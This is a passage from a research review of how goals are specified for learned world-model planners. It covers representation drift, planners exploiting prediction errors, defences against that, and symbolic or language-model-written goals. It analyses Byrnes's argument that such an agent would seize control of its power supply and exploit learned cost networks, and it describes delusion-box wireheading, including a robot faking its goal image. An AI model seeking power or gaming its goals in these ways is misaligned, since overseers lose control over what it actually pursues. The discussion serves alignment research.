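When the robot had no full cup, it used to bring an empty one. Now it leaves the plate bare, because re-encoding the photograph made fullness part of the goal without anyone deciding that it should be. Only a person can say whether fullness mattered. If the encoder instead stopped representing cups, every outcome in the table would score 0 and the goal would no longer guide the search. Strohm and colleagues found much the same problem in a model whose encoder left small objects out of the latent state.

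Freezing the encoder, so that it stops learning once people have set the goal, prevents all three changes. But the model can then never learn to tell full cups from empty ones, even if its owner later wants it to.

### Experiments with changing representations

Stale coordinates are a well-known problem in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy that takes a goal as input. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) describes an agent that encodes both its current view and a goal image with an encoder trained on images from random behaviour. As the agent improves, it can reach places that were not in those training images, where the encodings may be arbitrary.

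An obvious remedy is to keep training the encoder on pictures of the new places. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) point out in *Imagine Beyond!* that this keeps changing the meaning of the latent codes the agent receives as goals, which makes its policy unstable. A delayed encoder, which gives the policy codes from an older copy of the network, reduces the instability. They still want the encoder to learn, because an agent that explores needs a representation that covers what it finds.

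Hierarchical agents have a version of the same difficulty. A high-level policy sets subgoals as points in a latent space, and a low-level policy tries to reach them. If the space changes, the low-level policy has to relearn what each point means. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021) adds a penalty that limits how much the representation can change in each update, since simply slowing down the learning would also delay useful subgoals. With the method in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the subgoal space did not change significantly from 5 million training steps onwards in a simulated walking task. A representation can therefore stabilize while the task stays the same, but this is weaker evidence about an agent that keeps meeting new tasks.

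*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) updates its encoder after each new task and then recomputes the codes of all the behaviour it has stored. Re-encoding a goal photograph solves the problem in the same way. Both methods require the system to keep the original data, so neither works for a goal that exists only as a list of numbers.

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, provides the clearest evidence of what happens without such a cure. He trained a DreamerV3-style agent on small grid worlds, one task after another. In one experiment, he let the agent master a task, froze its policy and went on training the world model on a second task, without replaying data from the first. Across three random seeds, the policy's scores on the first task fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07, out of a maximum of 1. The further training had changed the latent states that the frozen policy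 took as input.

Parts that kept learning alongside the world model did far better. In a chain of four tasks, Nijjer kept all the old recordings in the training data and measured how well the reward network still separated successful moments from ordinary ones in the task that the agent always forgot. At the end, it separated them 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as well as when the agent had just learned the task. The latent space drifted in these runs too, but the reward network adapted to the drift. This suggests that a learned recogniser in a goal slot can keep its meaning if people keep training it on the old examples. The experiments used a fairly small network and simple worlds, and the part that failed when frozen was a policy, which may be more sensitive to drift than a cost function.

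In language models, *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) corrects the reward with a function that reads a network's internal representation of a prompt and a response. If such a function's output changes by at most L per unit of change in its input, drift in the representation can change the output by at most L times the size of the drift. With a frozen encoder there is no drift. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the function's output was 0.002 with a frozen encoder and 0.087 when the function read the model being trained.

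One set of experiments suggests that the quality of a goal's encoding may matter less than all this implies. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave agents in mazes a goal representation that exactly reflected the number of steps between places, then corrupted it. Even large corruptions made almost no difference to success, whereas the same interventions on the representation of the agent's current position more than doubled success. But these agents learned policies from recorded data, and a policy can learn to interpret an awkward goal code as long as the code stays the same. A planner that measures distance with a fixed formula cannot adjust in this way. The experiments also did not change the code partway through an agent's lifetime, so they do not test drift.

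### What freezing costs

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest case against freezing. Its planner plans toward goal images and keeps learning as it acts. After each short sequence of actions, it compares the new observation with its prediction, makes one small correction to the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and plans again. It returns to its original weights at the start of every episode. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, a frozen model succeeded 53 percent of the time and the adapting one 66 percent. Adapting the predictor's first layer instead of its last raised success to 79 percent. The gain was larger still for models with little training. One trained on only 1,000 recordings of a single block shape went from 28 to 61 percent on that shape.

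They also tested whether the encoder has to learn too. When only the block's shape changed, adapting the predictor alone worked about as well as adapting both. It worked less well when the scene's appearance or the maze's layout changed, because the error came in through the encoder. They conclude that world models should keep learning after deployment. Freezing the encoder thus protects the goal but worsens performance in places that look unfamiliar.

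Freezing a world model can hurt an agent more as time passes. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) compares agents that learn from imagined experience in two puzzle games. An agent whose world model was frozen after its initial training kept up at first but then stopped improving, while one whose world model continued to learn kept improving. When Nijjer froze a world model after one task, the agent never learned the next task, though he ran this with only one seed.

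Some researchers freeze the encoder and let only the predictor learn. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a LeWorldModel and a network that estimates the task score from a latent state, then froze the encoder and the score network. They changed how actions work in four simulated tasks, for example by turning every commanded movement by 90 degrees, and let the predictor learn from 500 episodes. Across eight such changes, the average best score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. They deliberately kept the rule for valuing the results of actions fixed, so the planner could improve only by predicting those results better. They add that the method is not designed for cases where the appearance of the scene or the task itself also changes.

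### A frozen encoder does not fix the goal completely

Updating only the predictor leaves the goal image's latent state and the cost formula unchanged. It can still change where the planner steers, because the planner scores predicted states, and prediction errors affect those scores.

Suppose a latent state is a single number, the goal is 10, and the predictor overestimates the result of every action by 2. The planner picks an action that it predicts will end at 10, but the true result is 8. Planning again does not help because the model predicts that staying still at 8 will end at 10, so the robot stops there. In general, if every prediction is too high by the same amount b, a planner aiming at g behaves as if its goal were g − b.

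Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, measured this effect in a block-pushing task. Before each replanning step, they reset the simulator to that moment, tried nine different short action sequences and compared each result with the model's prediction. The average of the nine errors is the shared offset b, and the remainder depends on the action. The offset made up 43 to 79 percent of the error, depending on the block's shape.

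They then tested how much of the benefit of learning during a task comes from correcting the offset. They took the planner from *AdaJEPA*, updated only its predictor, and computed the part of each update that shifted all predictions equally. Adding just this shift to the frozen model produced most of the improvement. The figures below are success rates for one block shape that was in the training data and one that was not.

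| Predictions used for planning | Familiar shape | New shape |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Frozen model plus the shared shift | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Adapted model without the shared shift | 47.3% | 22.7% |
| Frozen model corrected for the current episode's average error | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Frozen model with the previous episode's correction | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The last row shows that a correction learned in one episode can fail in the next. A shift that had moved the effective goal back to the right place now moved it somewhere else, and the planner did worse than with no correction. Niu and colleagues therefore reset the fast corrections after every episode. A second part of their system learns more slowly from many episodes and keeps what it learns.

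Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring meaning drift in a planner. Niu and colleagues measured how far goals were displaced in latent space and how this affected success, but did not identify which real arrangement of the block each displaced goal corresponded to. The other experiments measured scores, stability or prediction error. None of them kept a goal image fixed while a planner's encoder went on learning and recorded how the real outcomes favoured by that goal changed. Such a test would be fairly easy in a simulator. Researchers could repeat Hu and colleagues' rank correlation between latent distance and the true task state, using the same pairs of images at intervals during further training.

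### Can a cost be immutable if its inputs are not?

Commentators on LeCun's proposal for immutable cost terms have asked how much immutability helps if the terms depend on latent variables whose meanings drift as the world model keeps learning. For example, a rule might add 10 to the cost whenever the seventh number in the latent state exceeds 0.5, because that number indicates that a hot pan is near a person. If later training makes the seventh number track the pan's temperature instead, the rule will be unchanged but will no longer protect anyone.

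Nijjer's frozen policy is evidence for this objection. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues looks more reassuring. They ran the *AdaJEPA* method with a frozen score network, and the average score was 0.297 when the last part of the encoder kept learning and 0.299 when the whole encoder was frozen. The frozen score network therefore worked about equally well when the encoder changed slightly. However, the encoder's updates were very small and the system discarded them after each episode, so drift had no time to build up.

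Defenders of the design reply that immutability is a matter of speed, since every part of a system changes eventually, if only when engineers release a new version. If the world model learns slowly enough, or changes only between versions, people can recheck the cost terms each time and retrain any recognisers that the terms depend on. Nijjer's reward network gives this reply some support, because it kept up with a drifting latent space by continuing to train on old examples. *Before We Adapt* (2026) gives a reason to recheck, since it found that a learned latent state doesn't automatically represent shared information in a stable way when physical conditions change. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), even exchanging one frozen encoder for another, while keeping the predictor and planner fixed, changed the range over which planning worked, between five and ten steps.

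Slow updating loses much of what Wang and colleagues gained by learning after every few actions. A compromise would be to let the predictor learn quickly within an episode, then reset it to a version people had checked. The encoder and cost function would change only between versions. This could work where the machine's surroundings behave differently from those in training, but would help less where they look different.

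Engineers could recheck the goal using a set of photographs of outcomes that people have ranked from best to worst. After each update, they would compute every photograph's cost against the goal and look for changes in the order. The reweighted encoder would fail this test at once, because the picture with the misplaced cup would overtake the one with the misplaced gripper. A split category is harder to catch, because someone would have to include a picture of an empty cup before knowing that the model had begun to treat it differently from a full one.

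## What happens when the planner searches for plans that score well?

A cost function can rank a set of test photographs correctly and still fail when a planner uses it. People fill such a set with outcomes they can think of, whereas a planner scores hundreds or thousands of candidate plans and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the predictions contain errors, the chosen plan is more likely than the others to have a predicted cost that is too low. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

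### More candidates, larger errors

Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 10. Each predicted cost has an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Although each prediction is right on average, the lowest of several predictions will be below 10 on average.

| Candidates | Average lowest predicted cost | True cost of that plan | Gap |
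|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 10 | 7.7 |

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this gap as σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of candidates. The formula slightly overestimates the gap here, giving 7.4 for 1,000 candidates. Halving the errors halves the gap, but cutting the search from 10,000 candidates to 100 shrinks it by only about a third.

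The gap does no harm when all the plans are equally good. But we can add one good plan that resembles the training data and has a true cost of 6, which the model predicts exactly. The planner picks this plan 79 percent of the time against 10 of the unreliable plans, 10 percent of the time against 100, and almost never against 1,000. A wider search therefore makes the robot behave worse, even though the goal and the model are the same.

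These figures only illustrate the effect, because in real planners the errors are not independent and the cross-entropy method draws new candidates near earlier ones that scored well. Adding the same error to every predicted cost would not change the planner's choice. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the largest error in any candidate's predicted cost. This is a simpler relative of the bound that Hu and colleagues gave for SCALE. The paper calls a plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost a "hole". A model can have a tiny average error and still contain a hole whose predicted cost is low enough that the planner chooses it.

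### Wrong predictions and wrong costs

A plan's score can be wrong because the model mispredicts the outcome, or because the cost function misjudges an outcome that the model predicted correctly. Learned planners can have both problems. STRIPS had the first when it planned for the robot to climb on a box, which the real robot could not do. It had little of the second, because a theorem prover could check exactly whether a predicted list of facts satisfied the goal. The goal formula could leave out something people cared about, but it contained no random error for a search to exploit.

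A planner can also fail by missing a good plan. To tell whether the search or the scores caused a failure, Jia and colleagues used tasks with a known solution and scored that solution with the planner's own cost function. If it scored better than every candidate they compared it with, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the scores were the problem. With DINO-WM on Push-T, 17 of 20 failures in one set of tasks came from the search. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, all 67 failures came from the scores.

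Jia and colleagues then asked which part of the Metaworld scores was wrong. When they computed the cost from the image the robot actually reached, a successful plan scored better than a failed one 94 percent of the time. When they used the predicted outcome instead, this fell to 54 percent, close to chance. In one trial, the model predicted an open door, but the robot left it half open. The cost function therefore ranked real outcomes well, and the planner failed because it chose plans whose outcomes the model had mispredicted.

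A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with one world model and rose from 27 to 34 with another, but chance could explain the rise. On Push-T, where the search was the weak point, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the predictions are good and the cost is wrong. In a two-room world, a LeWorldModel's predictions 75 steps ahead had 19 percent of the error from assuming nothing moves. But the cost, the squared latent distance to the goal, stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units away and fell beyond about 120 units. At that range, the planner could lower the cost by moving the agent farther from the goal, and a more accurate predictor would not have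 prevented this.

Even a perfect hand-built model would not prevent every failure. *IMWM* (2026) reports a test in which a planner used the true dynamics of its simulated world instead of a learned predictor. The planner barely improved, and did slightly worse on one task, because its limited search still missed good plans.

### Accuracy where the planner goes

Researchers usually judge a world model by its prediction error on recordings not used in training. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that people train the model to predict accurately but then use it to get reward. With one model, they got a reward of 176 on a pole-balancing task. A program then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the model worse at predicting real data.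 The reward fell to 98, while the model's fit to the data improved slightly.

Lambert and colleagues first tried giving more weight in training to situations near the best known trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but someone must already know that trajectory. Three years later, Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed several families of solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and wrote that how best to learn a model was still unresolved.

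One reason for the mismatch is that an average counts every error equally. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation, but only six affect which action is right. Two models whose total errors differed by 1 percent had very different success rates. One made its errors on the irrelevant numbers and succeeded 97 percent of the time, while the other made its errors mostly on the relevant ones and succeeded 37 percent of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers.

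Which errors matter also depends on the goal. In a second task, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard, and models with the same total error changed order in the ranking. A planner that passed its tests with one goal may therefore fail when someone edits the goal, if the new goal depends on something the model predicts badly.

The other reason is that planners reach states that the recordings don't cover. You et al. trained models on Push-T and the two-room world and compared two measures of accuracy. The rank correlation with planning success was 0.024 for error on held-out recordings and 0.62 for accuracy on the states that the planner's candidate plans reached. On Push-T, three models with similar errors on held-out recordings (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103) had success rates ranging from 78 to 92 percent. However, the study used only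 three random seeds per setting, and choosing models by the second measure worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

Other tests also show that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to planning success. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the version of LeWorldModel with the lowest one-step error of the three tested performed worst on distant goals, although the versions also differed in how much history they took as input. *ATM* (2026) reports that planning success depends more on how easily the action can be inferred from two successive latent states than on prediction loss.

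### Byrnes's argument about a learned cost

These planners push blocks and open doors, but Steve Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that searching for low costs would be dangerous in a much more capable agent built to LeCun's design. He begins with costs that are easy to measure, such as a low battery, which a gauge can report accurately. If the agent predicts that people may not recharge it, plans that give it control of its own power supply will score better than plans that leave charging to them. Similar reasoning applies to costs for damage or boredom. The scores in the battery example are correct, but the goal includes no requirement about how the battery stays full.

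LeCun's social drives, such as the one for joy in nearby people, might balance these, but he does not say how to build them. Byrnes suggests a method. People watch video from the robot and rate, from 1 to 10, whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted total of these ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

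In this design, the frozen network must judge situations unlike those the raters saw, and the critic must estimate the future intrinsic cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both would make some mistakes even if new situations arose at random. Byrnes's main point is that the agent searches for whatever scores well, so the new situations it reaches are not random.

He illustrates the first problem with an imagined agent that finds films of happy people satisfying, starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd textures score even better. The second problem becomes serious once an agent can invent technology, because it can then consider actions unlike anything in history. If the critic mistakenly rates one of them as excellent, the search will tend to find it. Machine-learning researchers have no general method for making networks robust to inputs chosen to fool them.

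A commenter on the post objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes latent states as input, while Byrnes's network takes video. Byrnes accepted that this might ease the first problem, but expected it to make labelling harder, since people would have to rate states they cannot interpret. Another commenter suggested building on a network that had already learned to predict video and text. Byrnes replied that he had assumed such standard practices and that the difficulty was a different one.

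There is some small-scale evidence for the first problem. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, planning with the published LeWorldModel succeeded 34 percent of the time with a learned cost and 70 percent with a simpler linear cost. The learned cost was trained on encodings of real images, but the planner applied it to predicted states, which had drifted away from those encodings. In the Metaworld results, the search exploited the world model even though the cost scored real outcomes well, a weakness that Byrnes's two problems do not cover. Nobody has tested his argument directly, which would take a learned measure of human joy and a planner able to search far beyond short movements. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, from July 2026, Byrnes still expects successful systems based on reinforcement learning and search to be ruthless. He excludes today's language models from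 the argument because he thinks they learn mostly by imitation.

### How well do the defences work?

An obvious defence is to penalise plans whose outcomes the model is unsure about. Engineers can train several predictors, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree about a plan. The planner then minimises

cost = J + λU

where U is the disagreement and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example, suppose U is 2 for each unreliable plan and 0 for the good one. With λ = 2, every unreliable plan costs 4 more. The planner now picks the good plan 97 percent of the time against 1,000 unreliable plans, but only 73 percent of the time against 10,000, so a wider search needs a heavier penalty.

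The penalty can also rule out good new plans. An unfamiliar plan with a true cost of 3 would score 7 even if the model predicted its outcome perfectly, so the planner would choose the familiar plan, which scores 6. Byrnes sees some promise in penalties for leaving familiar territory, but thinks the obvious versions would severely limit an agent's ability to learn and do research. Predictors trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

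There is little direct evidence for these penalties in planners that aim at goal images. A paper by You and colleagues proposes one but doesn't test it. Lambert and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks, but without a penalty for disagreement. In the pole-balancing task, even an ensemble fell short of full performance when each member gave one definite prediction. Networks that predicted a range of outcomes did better.

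Keeping the search near the training data has stronger support. The cross-entropy method normally starts with random actions, which for a four-legged robot means unrelated twitches of eight joints. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to turn short recorded movements into codes that follow a bell curve, and to turn codes back into movements suited to the robot's current state. Its planner searches over codes, so even the random candidates resemble recorded behaviour.

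On goals 80 steps away, average success across four tasks and three world models rose from 42 to 62 percent. When the four-legged robot had to cross two cells of a maze, success rose from 0.4 to 38 percent. The model was no more accurate on recordings, but it was usually more accurate on the candidates that the planner drew first. The gains disappeared when the team removed the part of training that matches the codes to the planner's bell curve. This is good evidence that it matters where the planner draws its candidates from, though some of the improvement may come from focusing the search on sensible movements.

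Jia and colleagues went further on Metaworld and did not let the model choose the actions. They found the 30 recorded action sequences whose starting and final hand positions best matched the task, averaged them and carried out the result. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, whereas letting a world model choose among the same 30 sequences solved at most 87. On Push-T, where the path has to be precise, averaging solved 44 of 96 tasks, while a normal search that started from recorded sequences solved 80 with DINO-WM. Averaging involves no search, so it can't exploit the model's errors. But it also doesn't use the goal image to score plans, so it can pursue a new goal only if the recordings contain something close to it.

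Limiting the search has given mixed results, because it can keep the planner from choosing overrated plans but can also stop it before it finds a good one. In the two-room world, Couso Coddou and colleagues' planner succeeded 94 percent of the time on distant goals after one round of sampling and 69 percent after repeated refinement. But *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search raised the success rate using the same score. On Push-T, a single search over 9,000 candidates succeeded 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.1 percent for repeated planning with 1,920 candidates in total.

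Engineers can also train the model on the plans that mislead it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied gradient planners, which improve a plan by small adjustments instead of sampling many candidates. In a maze, these planners kept improving the predicted outcome while the real outcome hardly improved. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between the two in that maze, so how strongly a planner exploits the model's errors depends on the search method as well as the model.

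They tried two remedies. In one, they ran the planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the results. In the other, adversarial training, they made small changes to recorded actions and latent states, chosen to increase the model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict well despite them.

| Task | Gradient planner | Trained on its own plans | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
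|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped on only one task and did not shrink the gap between predicted and real costs. Adversarial training shrank that gap and raised success by 34 percentage points on a fourth task. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that showing the model more of the states a planner visits is not enough by itself. Adversarial training also made the cost change more smoothly as the actions changed, which left fewer false low points where the search could end up.

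### Goals about the world and goals about observations

Better predictions would not fix a goal that refers to the wrong thing. An agent whose goal concerns its observations can satisfy it by changing what it observes, as the agent in de Blanc's corridor could by covering its sensor. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another.

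Their goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a pattern, and the value of success halves with each step. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes five steps, for a value of 1/32, while the box can produce fake observations that match the pattern in as few as two steps, for a value of 1/4. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, using it is worth at least p/4, so the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/8.

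Ring and Orseau argue that agents seeking reward or correct predictions would also use the box. One that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on it, because the agent learns nothing about the rest of the world from observations it has made up. These agents are all idealised, with more computing power than any real machine, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their conclusions rather than formally proving them. Still, the problem does not come from an error in the agent's model, because the better the agent understands the box, the more certain it can be that using it will work.

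A robot given a photograph as its goal could use a simple version of the same trick. It could hold a print of the photograph in front of its camera, and the encoder might give the resulting image a latent state close to the goal. A planner would be unlikely to find this trick using a model trained only on recordings of an arm moving objects, because such a model has little basis for predicting the result. A model that had learned more about cameras and photographs could predict it.

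In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responds to the delusion box by defining the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that knows it has put a print in front of the camera can still infer that the cup is on the floor. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The goal must also refer to the cup itself. STRIPS had such goals because people had named each object in its model. A distance between latent states refers to the cup only as far as the encoder distinguishes a cup from a picture of one.

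## Can goals be stated in named concepts that a learned model shares with people?

A goal like On(cup, plate) avoids some of the trouble with goal images because it doesn't include the gripper or the shadows. To use it, a planner needs something in its world model that corresponds to "cup", "plate" and "on". People can supply these names and let the system learn the rules that connect them, or the system can invent its own symbols. A language model can also write the rules, or people can look for the concepts inside a neural network that already predicts well.

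### People name the facts and the system learns the rules

Action-model learning stays closest to STRIPS. People choose the predicates and the names of the actions, and the system learns from recordings what each action requires and changes. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) does this with recordings that have a complete list of true facts at the start and end but only pictures in between. The system also has to work out which actions took place.

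One network looks at a picture and estimates the probability that each fact is true. Another guesses which action came between two successive states. A third component stores the probability that each action requires, adds or deletes each kind of fact. If a fact is true with probability p, and the action adds it with probability a and deletes it with probability d, the system predicts that afterwards the fact is true with probability

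p(next) = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the system gives Holding(A) a probability of 0.1 before a pick-up and has learned that pick-up adds this fact with probability 0.9 and never deletes it. It predicts Holding(A) with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 after the pick-up. If the picture network gives Holding(A) a probability of only 0.3 for the next picture, training adjusts both the rule and the picture network to bring the two probabilities closer.

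The networks can also reach agreement on a consistent but false account of the pictures. To prevent this, Xi and colleagues regularly give a few recordings to a solver. It looks for facts, actions and rules that obey the logic of planning exactly and stay as close as possible to the networks' guesses, and the networks then train on its answers. The written facts at both ends of each recording help keep the predicates tied to their human meanings. In all six tests, which included two versions of the blocks world and the Tower of Hanoi, the learned rules matched the true ones without error, once the team had matched up the action names. (The system treats those names as arbitrary labels.)

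A person could give On(A,B) to a planner that uses these rules, and could read the rules as easily as those of STRIPS. The weak point is still the link to the camera, which is now a trained network. In one of the blocks tests, the network judged 97.8 percent of facts correctly. With 36 facts per picture, that is an average of nearly one mistake per picture. If the network wrongly judged On(A,B) to be true, a robot could stop before it had stacked the blocks.

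Recordings may also not be enough to determine the rules. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the pictures and compared their system, NeSyAM, with ROSAME-I, an earlier system by Xi, Gould and Thiébaux. The six tasks had 191 pairs of an action and a predicate. In 90 pairs, the action requires or changes the fact that the predicate describes, and in the other 101 the two are unrelated. The table shows how many pairs each system got right.

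| Pairs | System | Nothing hidden | Random areas hidden | Areas involved in the action hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 relevant | NeSyAM | 90.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| 90 relevant | ROSAME-I | 87.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |
| 101 irrelevant | NeSyAM | 28.3 | 36.3 | 24.3 |
| 101 irrelevant | ROSAME-I | 96.3 | 46.3 | 59.0 |

NeSyAM handles hidden areas well because it looks for a sequence of states that fits the whole recording. But even with nothing hidden, it wrongly included about 73 of the irrelevant facts in an action's rule. Kikaj and colleagues explain that recordings of successful actions show what was true at the time, but not what had to be true. If the light was on in every recording, the data fit both a rule that requires light and one that ignores it. A planner with the stricter rule would find no way to achieve On(A,B) in the dark. Recordings with the light sometimes off would show which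 rule is correct.

With this method, people no longer have to write action rules, but they still choose the ontology, as Shakey's designers did. Someone also has to say which facts are true at the ends of the recordings, much as SCALE's training relied on task states from a simulator.

### Symbols that the system invents

LatPlan uses no human predicates. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) trained it on pairs of unlabelled pictures taken before and after an action in puzzles such as the 8-puzzle and Sokoban. One network compresses each picture into a list of true-or-false values and reconstructs the picture from that list. Each value becomes a proposition with a name such as z0 or z1. Other networks sort the changes between pictures into actions and learn what each action requires and changes. LatPlan writes the propositions and actions in PDDL,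 the standard language for planning problems, so an ordinary planner can use them. In one example, a planner found a 14-step solution to a scrambled picture puzzle with 15 sliding tiles.

A goal in one of LatPlan's models begins "z3 and not z7" and continues to z199. It has the same form as a STRIPS goal, but people can't read it because nobody chose what the symbols stand for. Users instead supply a picture of the goal, and the network converts the picture into the formula. They can follow the resulting plan because the network can turn each planned state back into a picture.

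A PDDL goal could mention only z3 and leave out the irrelevant parts of the picture, but someone would first have to find out what z3 means. Asai and colleagues note that LatPlan handles only tasks with a single goal state and needs retraining when new objects appear. The blocks rules that Xi and colleagues learned don't need this retraining, because a rule about pick-up(x) applies to any block.

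LatPlan's symbols can also be unstable. Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that some propositions changed value at random when the network encoded the same picture twice, or encoded it with a little noise added. The reconstructed pictures still looked right because they did not depend on those propositions. The planner, however, treats each encoding as a different situation, and if ten propositions behave like this, a single picture has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible encodings. The planner may then explore the same real situation many times. It may also find no plan if its rules lead to one encoding of the goal picture and the goal formula contains another.

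These symbols change value while the model stays the same, so the problem differs from meaning drift, which requires a change to the model. To fix it, Asai and Kajino added a training term that pushes unused propositions towards "false", which made the symbols more stable and raised LatPlan's success rate.

Even a stable z3 would mean nothing to a user, and later researchers have tried to invent symbols closer to human ones. *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (2019) replaces LatPlan's propositions with predicates, which can apply to different objects. In 2025, Yichao Liang, Ashay Athalye and their respective colleagues described systems in which a model trained on pictures and text proposes predicates with names from human language, and the system keeps those that help it plan. Whether a predicate named "on" matches what people mean still depends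 on how well the model can tell from a picture that one thing is on another.

### Rules written by a language model

Language models have learned human vocabulary from text, so they can write the names and the rules. In 2023 Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL rules for more than 40 actions. After correcting the errors, they used the rules with a planner to solve 48 tasks. People can read and repair this kind of world model because it is text.

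Translating a goal is easier than writing a whole world model. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models goals that video game testers had written in informal English. Each model translated more than 92 percent of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 percent. Even at that rate, a batch of 20 goals has only a 44 percent chance of containing no errors, if errors are independent. The planner will pursue a mistranslated goal as long as it is valid PDDL, but someone who knows PDDL can check the goal before the planner runs. Nobody could do that with the planner from Strohm and colleagues, because its network turned a sentence into a list of numbers.

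Error rates for whole world models vary much more. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes planning rules and revises them in response to feedback. The rules had valid syntax 92.5 percent of the time with a model from Google's Gemma family, 37.7 percent with GLM 4.7 Flash and 6.6 percent with Llama 4 Scout. None of these was close to the strongest model available in late 2026, so the low figures are weak evidence of what the best models can do. Rules with valid syntax can still be wrong. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models kept writing rules that broke the stated requirement that a move's destination must be a peg, and they ran out of attempts before fixing the problem.

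*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether language models can correct faulty PDDL rules. It measures how closely a model's corrections match the right ones, but also requires the corrected rules to pass every test, since one remaining error can make a plan wrong. The experiments leave out a standard problem set whose names are deliberately misleading, on the ground that it can't show how well a language model uses the meaning of names. Names don't affect an ordinary planner, but a language model partly infers the rules from them. It might give "clean" its everyday meaning in a laboratory where the word has a stricter one.

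Language models can also write world models as program code. PoE-World, a 2025 system, combines many small programs that each predict one aspect of what happens in a game. It gives more weight to the programs that fit the observations. World models written in code or PDDL keep most of the readability of hand-built ones. But they don't include a way for a robot to recognise a clean cup, so someone still has to connect the word "clean" to the robot's camera images.

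### Looking for a concept inside a neural network

If people could find the right concept inside a neural world model, they would not need to rewrite the model in symbols. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed to "retarget the search" by finding the part of a trained network that searches for plans and connecting it to the part that represents the outcome people want. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, an essay written that year in a programme Wentworth supervised, replaces the learned search with one written by hand, so people only have to find the part that represents the outcome.

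The essay's target is everything that a particular person, the operator, values. Engineers train a world model purely to predict observations. One program then looks for the operator in the model and estimates how they would act in different situations. Another infers what they want from this behaviour. It favours goals that are short to describe and that the operator pursues well, in the sense that few randomly chosen ways of behaving would do better. In simplified form,

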